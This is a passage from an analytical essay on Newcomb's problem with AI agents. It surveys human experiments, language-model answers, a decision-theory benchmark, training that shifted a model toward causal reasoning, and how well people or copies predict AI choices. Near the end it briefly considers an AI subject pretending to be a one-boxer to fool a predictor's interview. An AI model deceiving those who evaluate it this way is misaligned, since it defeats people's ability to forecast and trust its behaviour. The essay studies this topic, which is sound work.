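| 2: boxes, no interaction first | 45.0% | 15.3% | – |
| 2: boxes, after interaction | 42.0% | 15.3% | – |
| 3: written scenarios | 26.7% | 10.6% | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, about 43% one-boxed in the AI groups and about 18% in the random groups. Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI framing multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. (Odds compare those who one-box with those who don't, so the percentage itself rose by a factor of only about 2.4.)

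In the second study, some participants first talked with a chatbot that asked about a recent expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, then told them it knew what they would do next. They one-boxed about as often as participants who had only read the words "AI system".

The third study used everyday situations without real money. In one, a company has interviewed you and already decided whether to hire you. It makes an offer only if its AI predicted that you would not interview elsewhere. You must now decide whether to interview with another equally attractive company, and declining corresponds to one-boxing. Across three such scenarios, people one-boxed more often when a human expert had made the prediction than when an AI had. So the mix of choices in a predictor's record depends partly on whether its subjects thought a human or an AI was predicting them.

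In the second study, participants also estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made if they played 100 times. The average estimate was about 62%, against about 50% for the random generator. With a prize of $3 and a sure sum of $1, r is one third and the break-even accuracy is 66.7%. At 62%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so the average belief did not justify one-boxing even on evidential decision theory.

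Some participants must have believed the AI was more accurate than that, and an evidential theorist among them could have had good reason to one-box. But the one-boxers did not rate the AI significantly more accurate than the two-boxers did, so confidence in the predictor can't fully explain their choice. Each participant was also asked only about the choice she had made, so she gave only one of the two hit rates needed to calculate J. A one-boxer who put a at 0.62 would have needed to put b above 0.71 for J to exceed one third.

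Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxing also requires a tendency to do what one expects oneself to do. Beliefs about free will had no detectable association with the choice, but one-boxers tended to know more about AI and to be more willing to take risks. Against a random generator, 15.3% of people still one-boxed, so some people leave the dollar even when nothing has predicted their choice. A predictor of people has to allow for such choices, which may not be equally common among AIs.

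### A forecast that people made more accurate

In the fourth study, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI predicted one-boxing in every round for half of them and two-boxing in every round for the other half. Its overall accuracy nevertheless rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

The improvement came entirely from changes in the participants' choices. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, participants kept finding Box B empty, and by the final round only 30.6% still one-boxed. When it always predicted one-boxing, the share of one-boxers hardly changed. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout.

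A constant forecast has a J of zero, but pooling the two groups makes the AI appear to have some insight into its subjects when it had none. Naito and Shirado's figures imply that about 49% of the group with the full boxes one-boxed in the last round. The pooled hit rates are then about 0.61 and 0.58, which gives an apparent J of 0.19. The forecasts had become correlated with the choices because people reacted to what they found in the boxes.

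If a predictor built its record over repeated games, part of its accuracy might come from such reactions. That part would disappear with an AI that plays only once or starts each game with no memory of earlier ones.

### Stated choices of philosophers and language models

In 2020 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their profession on 100 questions, including Newcomb's problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists the answers by speciality. Of the 1,071 philosophers who answered this question, 31% accepted or leaned toward one-boxing and 39% toward two-boxing. Most of the others were undecided or gave another answer. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two.

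Specialists answer very differently from the public. Among Gardner's readers who had a definite preference, 71% wanted one box, more than three times the share among decision theorists. A comparison between AIs and people therefore depends on which people are used.

Language models have been much more uniform. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* asked nine of them, from seven developers and with web search turned off, whether they would take one box or two. All nine chose one, although Mistral's model declined to answer at first and had to be asked again. If the models had just reflected the opinions of academic philosophers, at least some should have chosen two.

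The question gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, so the models' answers relied on assumptions. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini assumed a predictor more than 99% reliable, and several others called it near-perfect or took its reliability for granted. DeepSeek-R1's answer included a reason specific to machines: its choice follows from its programming and inputs, so a predictor with a model of its reasoning should foresee it. None of the quoted answers mentioned that the predictor's track record might come from predicting humans.

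Nine answers to one prompt are not much evidence. Even if they were independent draws from a single population of models, a true one-boxing rate of 72% would produce nine one-boxing answers out of nine about one time in twenty. The answers are not independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text. That text includes LessWrong, an online forum where many of the arguments for functional decision theory first appeared. In the forum's 2013 survey, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one.

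The essay also warns that the answers might depend on wording, and that a model's stated choice might differ from its actual one. A subject who hopes to fool a predictor has a motive to praise one-boxing and then take both boxes. The models in this survey made only hypothetical choices, whereas the participants in Naito and Shirado's first two studies kept the money.

Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a wider comparison by the philosopher David Freeborn, who gave the 2020 survey to various AI models. The models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn is wary of calling their answers beliefs, because a model may be playing a role that the prompt suggests, and its answers may shift as a conversation goes on. For example, in another informal test, Anthropic's model Claude Fable took two boxes under the standard wording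 of Newcomb's problem, but one box when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

### What happens when the prize shrinks

In the usual version, with a million dollars at stake, a model would choose one box whether it was comparing expected values or had learned that one-boxing is the answer to give. An informal test in early 2026 changed the prize to help distinguish these explanations. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, had all chosen one box in the usual version. The tester then asked whether they would change their answers if the opaque box could hold only $1,001.

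For a prize that small, an evidential theorist should take both boxes against a 99% predictor. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok 4 still chose one box, though Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer when asked again.

DeepSeek and Grok both assumed 99% accuracy and valued one-boxing at about $990 and two-boxing at about $1,010. DeepSeek gave this as its reason for switching to two boxes, but Grok still chose one. Claude argued that the logic of the problem was the same at any prize, but conceded that the million had made its first answer more appealing.

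Sticking with one box makes sense if a model assumes that the predictor is perfect, because one-boxing then pays $1,001 and two-boxing pays $1,000. But this doesn't justify Grok's choice, because Grok had assumed the predictor was 99% accurate.

The test has the same weaknesses as the earlier survey. It used very few prompts and no real money. Two of the models ran on the tester's own account, where saved preferences could have affected the answers, though repeating the questions anonymously gave much the same results. It also had no human comparison group. Nozick thought that most people would change their choice at some point as the two amounts grew closer. If he was right, the models that still chose one box when they could gain only a dollar by it were less sensitive to the stakes than most people are.

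### A benchmark for Newcomb-like problems

The Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is much larger, with 537 multiple-choice questions. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. The questions concern situations in which a model's behaviour is predicted or the model deals with copies of itself.

The benchmark separates knowing what a theory recommends from agreeing with it. It has 407 capability questions, such as what an evidential or a causal theorist would do in a given case. The other 130 are attitude questions about what the model itself favours. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, scores only the capability questions, because the attitude questions have no objectively correct answers. It puts the score for random guessing at 40%.

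*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. A model at that level can work out what each theory recommends. If it takes one box where a causal theorist would take two, that is probably not because it failed to follow the causal argument.

More capable models also lean further toward the evidential answers. The correlation between capability scores and evidential attitudes was about 0.8 across all the models compared, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The benchmark's makers don't know the cause. Stronger models may be better at working out which answer fits a preference that all the models share, but that would explain at most part of the trend. When the makers compared models that understood a particular scenario equally well, a model's general capability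 still helped to predict which answer it favoured.

These attitude scores need careful interpretation because, on a few questions, a model can give the answer that counts as "causal" without being inclined to two-box. Those questions ask whether an argument for one theory is any good, or whether an AI assistant must warn its user that a program will behave like a causal theorist.

The benchmark also rarely separates evidential from functional decision theory. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each to name the correct theory, both chose functional decision theory every time. A functional theorist takes both boxes when the predictor relies only on outward cues, so a model with strongly "evidential" scores might take both boxes against many of the predictors that could have produced a good record on humans.

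A high score also does not show that a model would ask whose choices the predictor's record contains. The benchmark's capability questions are designed around faithful predictions of the model's own behaviour, whereas an untested AI would have to find out whether predictions of its behaviour are faithful.

### Training that moves a model toward causal decision theory

A model's attitudes are not fixed. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a game between two copies of itself. The copies had the same weights and read the same prompt, but chose separately. This is a *twin prisoner's dilemma*, and in its basic version the payoffs were:

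| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | 2 | 0 |

The researchers wrote 32 versions, with subjects such as fishing boats, market stalls and haiku. In some, defecting against a cooperating copy earned 10 points instead of 2. The prompts avoided words like "prisoner", "cooperate" and "Newcomb", but Kimi regularly identified the game anyway.

The researchers trained Kimi with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well. Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by how well it would do, on average, against the other 15, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it.

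This procedure rewards defection more than cooperation, whatever share of the answers cooperate. If 90% cooperate, a cooperating answer scores about 0.8 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) and a defecting one 1.8. The average is 0.9, so training makes defection more common, even though answers score 1 when all cooperate and 0 when all defect.

Kimi's reasoning changed along with its choices. In a version about two market stalls, it concluded at the first training step that an identical copy would match its decision, so it kept its price up. At the last step, step 70, it argued that cutting the price earned more whatever the other stall did.

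With the payoffs in the table, the game is a Newcomb problem. Defecting gives the subject one extra point whatever the copy does, and the copy's cooperation gives the subject two, so r is 0.5. The copy acts as the predictor, and the probability that it fills the box equals the probability that the subject one-boxes.

Defection in this game does not by itself show that Kimi had moved toward causal decision theory. Hoang's formula defines J as the variance of Kimi's estimate of its own probability of cooperating, divided by u(1 − u), where u is the average of that estimate. If Kimi knows the probability exactly, J is zero, and an evidential theorist defects too. If it thinks every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the variance is 1/12, u is one half and J is one third, still below 0.5. An agent has evidential grounds for cooperating only if it thinks its probability of cooperating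 is near 0 or near 1 but is unsure which.

The better evidence comes from questions outside the game. Kimi was 3.4 times as likely after training as before to name causal decision theory as the correct one. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way, a net change of about 32% of the questions on which Kimi had favoured only the evidential answer before training. Seven of the 24 involved a predictor, so training also affected its answers to problems much closer to Newcomb's than the game was.

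The size of the change depended on the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but afterwards it agreed 18 times. Asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. A predictor that asked Kimi only the second question would have missed the change.

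The experiment used one model and a game that the researchers chose because it would show the effect with few resources. They think it very unlikely that developers train their commercial models on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. In more varied work with other agents, the pressure toward causal reasoning may be much weaker, and a developer might easily reverse it with other training. But Kimi's attitudes changed even though nothing in the training rewarded its views on decision theory, so a developer could also change a model's attitudes this way without intending to.

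### Forecasting AIs with a method calibrated on people

If nearly all AIs one-box, a predictor that knows only how people choose will often be wrong about AIs, even if it reads their cues correctly. Suppose it relies on a cue that 75% of one-boxers and 25% of two-boxers show, among people and AIs alike. About 43% of Naito and Shirado's participants one-boxed, so a participant without the cue would have had a 20% chance of one-boxing, and the predictor should expect two-boxing. But if 95% of AIs one-box, an AI without the cue has an 86% chance of one-boxing.

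A designer who noticed these errors could correct them by predicting one-boxing for every AI. Overall accuracy would rise from 75% to 95%, but J would fall from 0.5 to zero. An AI told only about the higher accuracy might think it had more reason to one-box, even though its earlier reason would be gone.

The stakes can produce a similar illusion. Suppose every AI takes one box when the prize is $1,000,000 and two when it is $1,001. A predictor that looks only at the prize will be right every time, so its hit rates over both games combined will be 1. Yet an AI playing for the million would find the box full whichever choice it made, because the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone playing for that amount. An AI therefore needs the hit rates at its own stakes. The $1,001 test suggests that real models differ from one another in how they respond to a smaller prize, so a predictor would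 have differences to detect. But it could not infer from people's responses that DeepSeek would switch and Grok would not.

Even a record on AIs can go out of date quickly, because a developer can change every copy of a model with a single update, while people change their minds about Newcomb's problem one at a time. A predictor that had tested thousands of copies of Kimi before the training would have had reliable hit rates for that version. But if it identified its subjects by the model's name, it would have kept making the old forecasts afterwards. A predictor that ran the current weights on the actual prompt would have picked up the change.

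## Do people who predict other people well also predict AI systems well?

A Newcomb predictor may be a person or rely on people's judgement, like the interviewer whose manner changes when she expects a subject to two-box. Its record on humans then carries over to AIs only as far as good judges of people are also good judges of AIs. In studies using economic games, a video game and exam questions, people forecast other people more accurately than they forecast AI systems.

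### Forecasting average choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports two experiments. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine economic decisions for small sums. They then forecast an AI chatbot's average choice when it decided for a human user in the same nine problems and a tenth. They read the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each forecast within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, answering without written reasoning, but participants did not know which model it was. In September, 300 new participants faced the same nine decisions and forecast other participants' choices instead.

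| Problem | People's average | Forecast for people | GPT-4o's average | Forecast for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 55.3% | 56.3% | 10.1% | 51.2% |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 49.3 | 48.5 | 24.1 | 48.6 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 20.1 | 23.9 | 48.9 | 31.7 |
| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them | 31.0 | 33.2 | 11.8 | 36.5 |

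The prisoner's dilemma is the closest of these to Newcomb's problem. Defecting earned a player 10 extra tokens and the other player's cooperation was worth 20, so r was 0.5, as in Kimi's training game. The average forecast was off by one percentage point for people and 41 points for GPT-4o.

No simple correction would have fixed the forecasts. GPT-4o gave away more than twice as many tokens as people did, but it cooperated far less often in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who pictured it as an unusually kind person would have predicted its gifts more accurately and its cooperation less accurately.

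To measure how far forecasters allowed for the difference between people and the AI, He and colleagues calculated a relative accuracy for each problem:

relative accuracy = 1 − |forecast − AI| / (|forecast − AI| + |forecast − people|)

The score is the fraction of the distance from people's average choice to the AI's average choice that the average forecast covers. It is 0 if the forecast matches people's choices and 1 if it matches the AI's. In the first experiment, 57.3% of participants cooperated, and on average they forecast a rate of 51.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's actual rate was about 47 points below theirs, and their forecast was only about 6 points below, so the score was 0.13. Scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

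One of these low scores is still too high. The first group bet 32.0 tokens on average and expected GPT-4o to bet 36.5, but it bet only 11.8. The group expected GPT-4o to bet more than they did when it actually bet less, yet their forecast scored 0.15 because the formula ignores direction.

The researchers fixed the formula, the model and the sample size before collecting data, in a plan called *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025). The plan did not include forecasts of people, which they added later. Because the two samples took part eight months apart and differed in demographics, He and colleagues do not emphasise the difference in accuracy. But the difference in average age, 44 versus 37, seems unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

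The participants forecast averages rather than individual subjects' choices, so neither experiment yields a J. This is a more serious problem for a Newcomb subject.

An accurate average doesn't require much insight into people. If every participant had simply forecast her own choice, the average forecast would have matched the average choice exactly. The individual forecasts were widely scattered. In the prisoner's dilemma, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 22 points for forecasts about people and 49 for forecasts about GPT-4o. Participants were better at forecasting people, but not nearly as good as one would think from the average of 56.3%.

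The accuracy of the forecasts of AI also depended on which AI was the subject. The researchers gave the same problems to three other models, which cooperated at very different rates.

| Model | Cooperation | Error of a 51.2% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.1% | 41.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 42.0 points |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.0% | 51.2 points |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 50.3% | 0.9 points |

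The same forecast would have been nearly perfect for Gemini-1.5-Flash. He and colleagues also expect that newer models may behave more as people imagine. If so, forecasts of those models' averages would improve even if no forecaster learned anything about AI.

### Projecting one's own choice

Participants' forecasts of GPT-4o also depended on what they had chosen themselves. He and colleagues call this *self-projection*, and measured it for each problem with a regression:

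forecast for the AI = constant + ρ × the forecaster's own choice

ρ would be 0 if forecasters ignored their own choices and 1 if they expected the AI to copy them exactly. It was between 0.15 and 0.49 in all nine problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, forecasters who cooperated expected about 15 percentage points more cooperation from GPT-4o than those who defected did.

Participants were probably not just repeating their earlier answers from memory. In the tenth problem, they predicted how GPT-4o would divide 200 tokens, a task they had not done themselves. Those who had given away more in the other sharing problems still expected GPT-4o to give away more in this one.

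People projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto the AI. On average, ρ for the AI was 0.87 times ρ for people. Projection is easier to justify with people, because a forecaster's own choice is a sample of one from the population she is forecasting. Her choice is evidence about GPT-4o only to the extent that GPT-4o resembles her.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) suggests why forecasters might use their own behavior as a guide to an AI's. People can draw on shared experience when they play against other people, but they have no established expectations about how a language model will behave. According to the paper's title, people expect such models to be rational. The participants in He and colleagues' study hardly seem to have expected this in the guessing game, where players all guess zero if they reason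 perfectly and expect one another to do the same. The participants' own guesses had averaged 50.7, and they expected GPT-4o to guess 48.6.

For a Newcomb predictor, pure self-projection would be useless with people and AIs alike, because it produces the same forecast for every subject.

Participants who used AI at least two days a week forecast about as accurately as those who used it less. Their errors were 0.13 points smaller on a 100-point scale, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Paying subscribers did slightly worse than everyone else, though that difference could also be due to chance. But someone who uses a chatbot to write emails rarely finds out how it plays a prisoner's dilemma, and participants in the experiment never learned whether their forecasts were right. Practice at predicting such choices, with feedback, might help more.

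The software detected 11% of participants copying text from the page, and their errors were about 15% smaller than other participants'. Some of them may have asked a language model for the answer. If so, their results are a poor guide to human judgement, but they hint that one AI may be able to predict another.

### Hit rates from a spaceship game

An earlier experiment measured hit rates separately for predictions about a person and about an AI. In 2022, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues asked 119 students to forecast the outcomes of lunar lander, a video game in which the player must land a spaceship between two flags before time runs out (*Human control redressed*, 2023). The AI was a neural network that had learned this one game by trial and error and had little in common with a modern language model.

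The students first played 30 rounds themselves and landed successfully in about one in ten. They then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by the AI and 20 by a human operator, each stopped 50% to 75% of the way through, and guessed how each would end. They could earn money for correct guesses. Both operators succeeded in 60% of the recordings. Only some students knew which operator was flying.

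If success takes the place of one-boxing and failure the place of two-boxing, the two hit rates give a J for each operator.

| | Successes forecast correctly | Failures forecast correctly | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator, named | 69.8% | 65.9% | 0.357 |
| AI, named | 61.6% | 54.2% | 0.158 |
| Human operator, not named | 65.6% | 66.2% | 0.318 |
| AI, not named | 58.6% | 57.5% | 0.161 |

When the students knew who was flying, J for the AI was 44% of J for the person. The gap was almost as large when they did not know, so prejudice about machines can't have caused most of it. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the way the AI flew. People often steadied the ship in the centre of the screen and then lowered it between the flags. The AI tended to steer outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the space between them. A student who took a ship outside the flags as a sign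 of failure could easily be right about the person and wrong about the AI.

Whether a drop of this size matters in Newcomb's problem depends on the stakes. Suppose a predictor has these hit rates, the small sum is $1,000 and the prize is $5,000, so r is 0.2.

| Hit rates used | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Better on the evidential calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator (a = 0.698, b = 0.659) | $3,490 | $2,705 | One-boxing, by $785 |
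| AI (a = 0.616, b = 0.542) | $3,080 | $3,290 | Two-boxing, by $210 |

An AI that followed evidential decision theory and relied on the human hit rates would one-box and get $210 less on average than if it two-boxed. With the usual prize of $1,000,000, r is 0.001 and one-boxing is better on average with either set of hit rates, by $356,000 with those for humans and by $157,000 with those for the AI.

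As with Finley's tornado forecasts, overall accuracy would have been misleading. When the operator was named, the students correctly predicted the outcome of 59% of the AI's landings, slightly less than the 60% they would have got by guessing "success" every time.

The students did not notice that the AI was harder to predict. When they estimated how many of their 20 guesses about each operator had been correct, their average estimates for the AI and the person were about the same. They estimated their accuracy on the AI nearly correctly and slightly underestimated their accuracy on the person. A predictor like them would sincerely tell an AI that it predicts AIs as well as people, so the AI could not learn about a loss of accuracy by asking.

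Students who landed more often in the game were no better at forecasting either, but they gave higher estimates of their own accuracy, by about 2 points for each additional 10 percentage points of successful landings.

These figures are the most useful for estimating how much J a human judge loses with an AI, but they come from one AI and one human operator. A more erratic human pilot might have been harder to forecast than the AI, and an AI that flew more conventionally might have been easier. The students were also predicting how well the pilot would perform, which isn't purely a matter of choice, so they had to judge the physics of the ship as well as the pilot's habits. In Newcomb's problem, a subject who has decided to take one box can hardly fail to take it, so the only difficulty is foreseeing the decision.

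### Judging a model's abilities as if it were a person

The first comparisons with language models were also about performance, this time on exam questions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. An early version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but whether it got a problem right was unrelated to how hard people found it.

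Participants nonetheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. As problems got harder for people, their forecasts fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32) as for a randomly chosen person (−0.65). They allowed for some difference, but the correct slope for ChatGPT was about zero. A forecaster who relied only on how hard people find each problem could have had a respectable J for people but would have had a J of about zero for ChatGPT.

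Feedback did not remove the error for everyone. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw each time whether their pick had succeeded. The AI succeeded on 66% of problems in both sets, while people succeeded on 78% in the first set and 23% in the second, so it was best to use the AI only for the second. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants still ended up giving it both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". A predictor who interviews a friendly, fluent AI may similarly find it harder to put aside what she knows about people.

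Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 similar judgements. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They left it unchanged for most random pairs of questions, but generalised between questions that seemed related. For instance, those who saw the model Llama-2 keep track of the players' positions in a football team became more confident that it would solve an almost identically worded problem, which it got wrong.

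In a small additional test, participants estimated whether the next answer would be right without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. Their estimates were better calibrated for people. When they were confident that an answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. This agrees with the result for the unnamed pilots, but the test covered only chemistry and logic questions, and only 15 people supplied the human answers.

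Vafa and colleagues also tested whether more capable models are easier to judge, by scoring how well people's expectations matched the actual performance of eight models. GPT-4 ranked first when users needed only 50% confidence before relying on a model, but last when they needed 99%, because a few good answers had made people too sure of it. The differences at 99% were very small, though, with all scores between 0.379 and 0.392.

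The models in both papers are now several generations old. Current models make few mistakes on questions like these, so a forecaster who always predicted success would nearly always be right, even if they were no better at judging AI.

### Forecasting a chatbot's character

More recent work comes closer to forecasting what an AI is inclined to do. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Before talking to it, they predicted how empathetic, honest, funny or formal it would be, among other traits. The researchers compared these predictions with scores they calculated from the model's internal activity as it processed the instructions.

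The predictions were significantly off for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Participants overestimated empathy, honesty and encouragement, and underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. But the predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, including a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. That corresponds to a J of about 0.48, on the same assumptions that gave a J of 0.26 for the questionnaires' correlation of 0.40.

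A forecaster can therefore be badly biased and still have a useful J, provided she sets her cut-off in the right place. If she expects too much honesty from every chatbot and uses a fixed cut-off, she may call nearly all of them honest, which would identify almost every honest chatbot but miss almost every dishonest one. She would do better to rank the chatbots and call the top half honest, because a bias that is the same for all of them doesn't affect their order.

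These participants also had an advantage that most Newcomb predictors would lack, since they had written the instructions themselves. Someone who has told a chatbot to be warm has good reason to expect warmth. The scores they were trying to match came from inside a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, before it had written anything to the user, so they were not observations of behaviour. Karny and colleagues add that their way of converting the ratings to a common scale may have exaggerated people's errors.

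To test whether a display of the model's internal state would help, the researchers showed about half of the participants a circular chart of the calculated traits before they started chatting. These participants later trusted their chatbot more than the others did, with an average of 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, but they did not rate themselves any better at foreseeing unintended behaviour. The study could not test whether the chart improved accuracy, because everyone had made their predictions before it appeared. If the chart increases trust but not accuracy, it could make a human predictor overconfident in her forecasts.

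The AI's own explanations can also help a predictor. Researchers call a model *simulatable* if a person who has its explanations can predict what it will do with new inputs. A Newcomb predictor who asks an AI for its views on the boxes and then forecasts its choice is in a similar position. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that such tests are hard to run with people at scale. The user study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, relied on 28 volunteers. Researchers therefore often use a second language model in place of the person. But that model can predict the answer without using the explanation, so its success is weak evidence that a person could do the same.

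*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also cites a 2024 finding that models' explanations are inconsistent when researchers change the question. The reasons an AI gives for one-boxing when the prize is $1,000,000 might therefore poorly predict what it would do if the prize were $10,000.

### From amateurs to a Newcomb predictor

The forecasters in these studies were students and members of the public. Even with the human pilot, their J was only 0.357, compared with 0.98 for the 99% predictor. We can't assume that this predictor would also keep 44% of its J with an AI, because it must have some method that they lacked. It may lose less of its J than they did if that method is a very good general theory of how agents reason, but it may lose all of it if the method is an extraordinary sensitivity to human faces and voices.

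In none of these studies did the AI have an incentive to influence the forecast. GPT-4o received a decision problem with no mention that anyone was predicting its answer, and the lunar lander network had no information beyond the game. A Newcomb subject that intends to take both boxes gains by passing for a one-boxer. People have the same incentive, so a predictor's record on humans already reflects how well people can pretend, but it contains no evidence of how well AIs can. If two-boxing AIs can answer interview questions exactly as one-boxing AIs do, a human judge who relies on the interview has a J of zero, however good she is at detecting pretense in people.

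## Can an artificial agent be easier to predict than a person?

A predictor who has an AI's program can copy it, give the copy the same problem and see what it does, so she doesn't need to be a good judge of character. If she also has the exact input and the random numbers that the AI will use, she can be right every time, which no one could do with a person. If she lacks either, her forecasts may carry no information.

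### Running a copy first

According to Neal, a predictor simulating a person would have to measure her brain in great detail and reproduce the room she deliberates in, because something as small as a broken pencil lead might change her mind. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and Neal expects that even a very good copy would sometimes choose differently. The owner of a digital computer, however, can copy its contents exactly. If an AI deliberates in an artificial environment, with no camera or other input from outside, the predictor can run a duplicate on a faster computer and know the choice before the AI makes it.

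An AI that might be the duplicate has a reason to one-box even under causal decision theory. Neal makes this argument about simulated people, whose choices cause the box to be full or empty. Suppose the AI assigns probability h to being the duplicate and cares only about what the original wins. One-boxing gains M if it is the duplicate and loses K if it is the original, so a causal theorist one-boxes when hM > (1 − h)K. With the usual amounts, h only has to exceed about one in a thousand. Neal doesn't assume that the argument applies to AIs, partly because it is unclear whether an AI and its exact duplicate would be two conscious beings or one.

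Developers already run models before release to forecast their behaviour. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a method in which researchers take recent conversations with an older model, delete its replies and have a new model write replacements. They then count the bad replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, this method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. But these forecasts are of rates, and a Newcomb predictor has to forecast a single choice. A company can know that a model will misbehave in one conversation in a thousand without knowing which one.

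### When the agent chooses at random

A language model usually calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, so two copies with the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose an AI one-boxes with probability s. The predictor runs one fresh copy, which makes its own random draws, and fills the box if the copy one-boxes.

For any given s, the copy and the AI both one-box with probability s². If the AI is unsure of s, it has to average over the possible values. Write m for the mean of s and Var(s) for its variance. The average of s² is then m² + Var(s), and the AI one-boxes with overall probability m. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that the box is full given that the AI one-boxes:

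a = m + Var(s)/m

The copy one-boxes and the AI two-boxes with average probability m − m² − Var(s). Dividing this by 1 − m gives the probability that the box is full given that the AI two-boxes:

1 − b = m − Var(s)/(1 − m)

J is the difference between the two:

J = Var(s)/(m(1 − m))

Hoang's theorem gives the same formula, because running a single copy amounts to filling the box with probability s.

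| What the AI believes about s | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.05, equally likely | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 0.8 or 0.2, equally likely | 68% | 0.36 |
| Exactly 0.9 | 82% | 0 |
| Exactly 0.9, and the copy repeats the AI's random draws | 100% | 1 |

The first case matches the earlier example with two types of subject. If the AI one-boxes, it is probably the type that nearly always one-boxes, so its copy probably did too.

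Now suppose the developer has run thousands of copies and told the AI that 90% of them one-box. The fresh copy and the AI both one-box 81% of the time and both two-box 1% of the time, so the forecast is right 82% of the time. But the box is full with probability 0.9 whichever choice the AI makes, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

Running more copies raises J only if s is uncertain. In the first case, going by the majority of three copies raises J from 0.81 to 0.89. J cannot exceed 0.90, because the AI's own draw is still unpredictable. If the AI knows that s is 0.9, a large number of copies would raise the predictor's accuracy to 90% but leave J at zero.

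The predictor can do better by repeating the AI's random draws. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed formula from a starting number, the *seed*. If the copy has the same seed and input as the AI, and the hardware does the calculations in exactly the same way, the copy will make the same choice. Both hit rates are then 1, so J is 1 even if the AI knows that s is 0.9.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between learning the odds of an agent's moves and learning which move it will make. Suppose a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent who learns only the odds gains no advantage, while one who can foresee each move can win every time.

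An agent's designer can exploit a predictor who learns only the odds. In another of their examples, Alice may lend $100,000 to Bob's robot, which will either earn her a $20,000 profit or steal the loan. She can pay a fee to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate. If she pays, she will lend to any robot that cooperates more than about 83% of the time, so Bob has no reason to supply one that cooperates more often. The loan then earns her too little to cover the fee, so the only stable outcome is that she refuses to lend. When simulation reveals the actual choice, as *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) assumes, both can end up better off.

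Something similar could happen in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is the likelier choice, an AI that one-boxes 51% of the time always finds it full and wins $1,000,490 on average. Nozick rules this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random.

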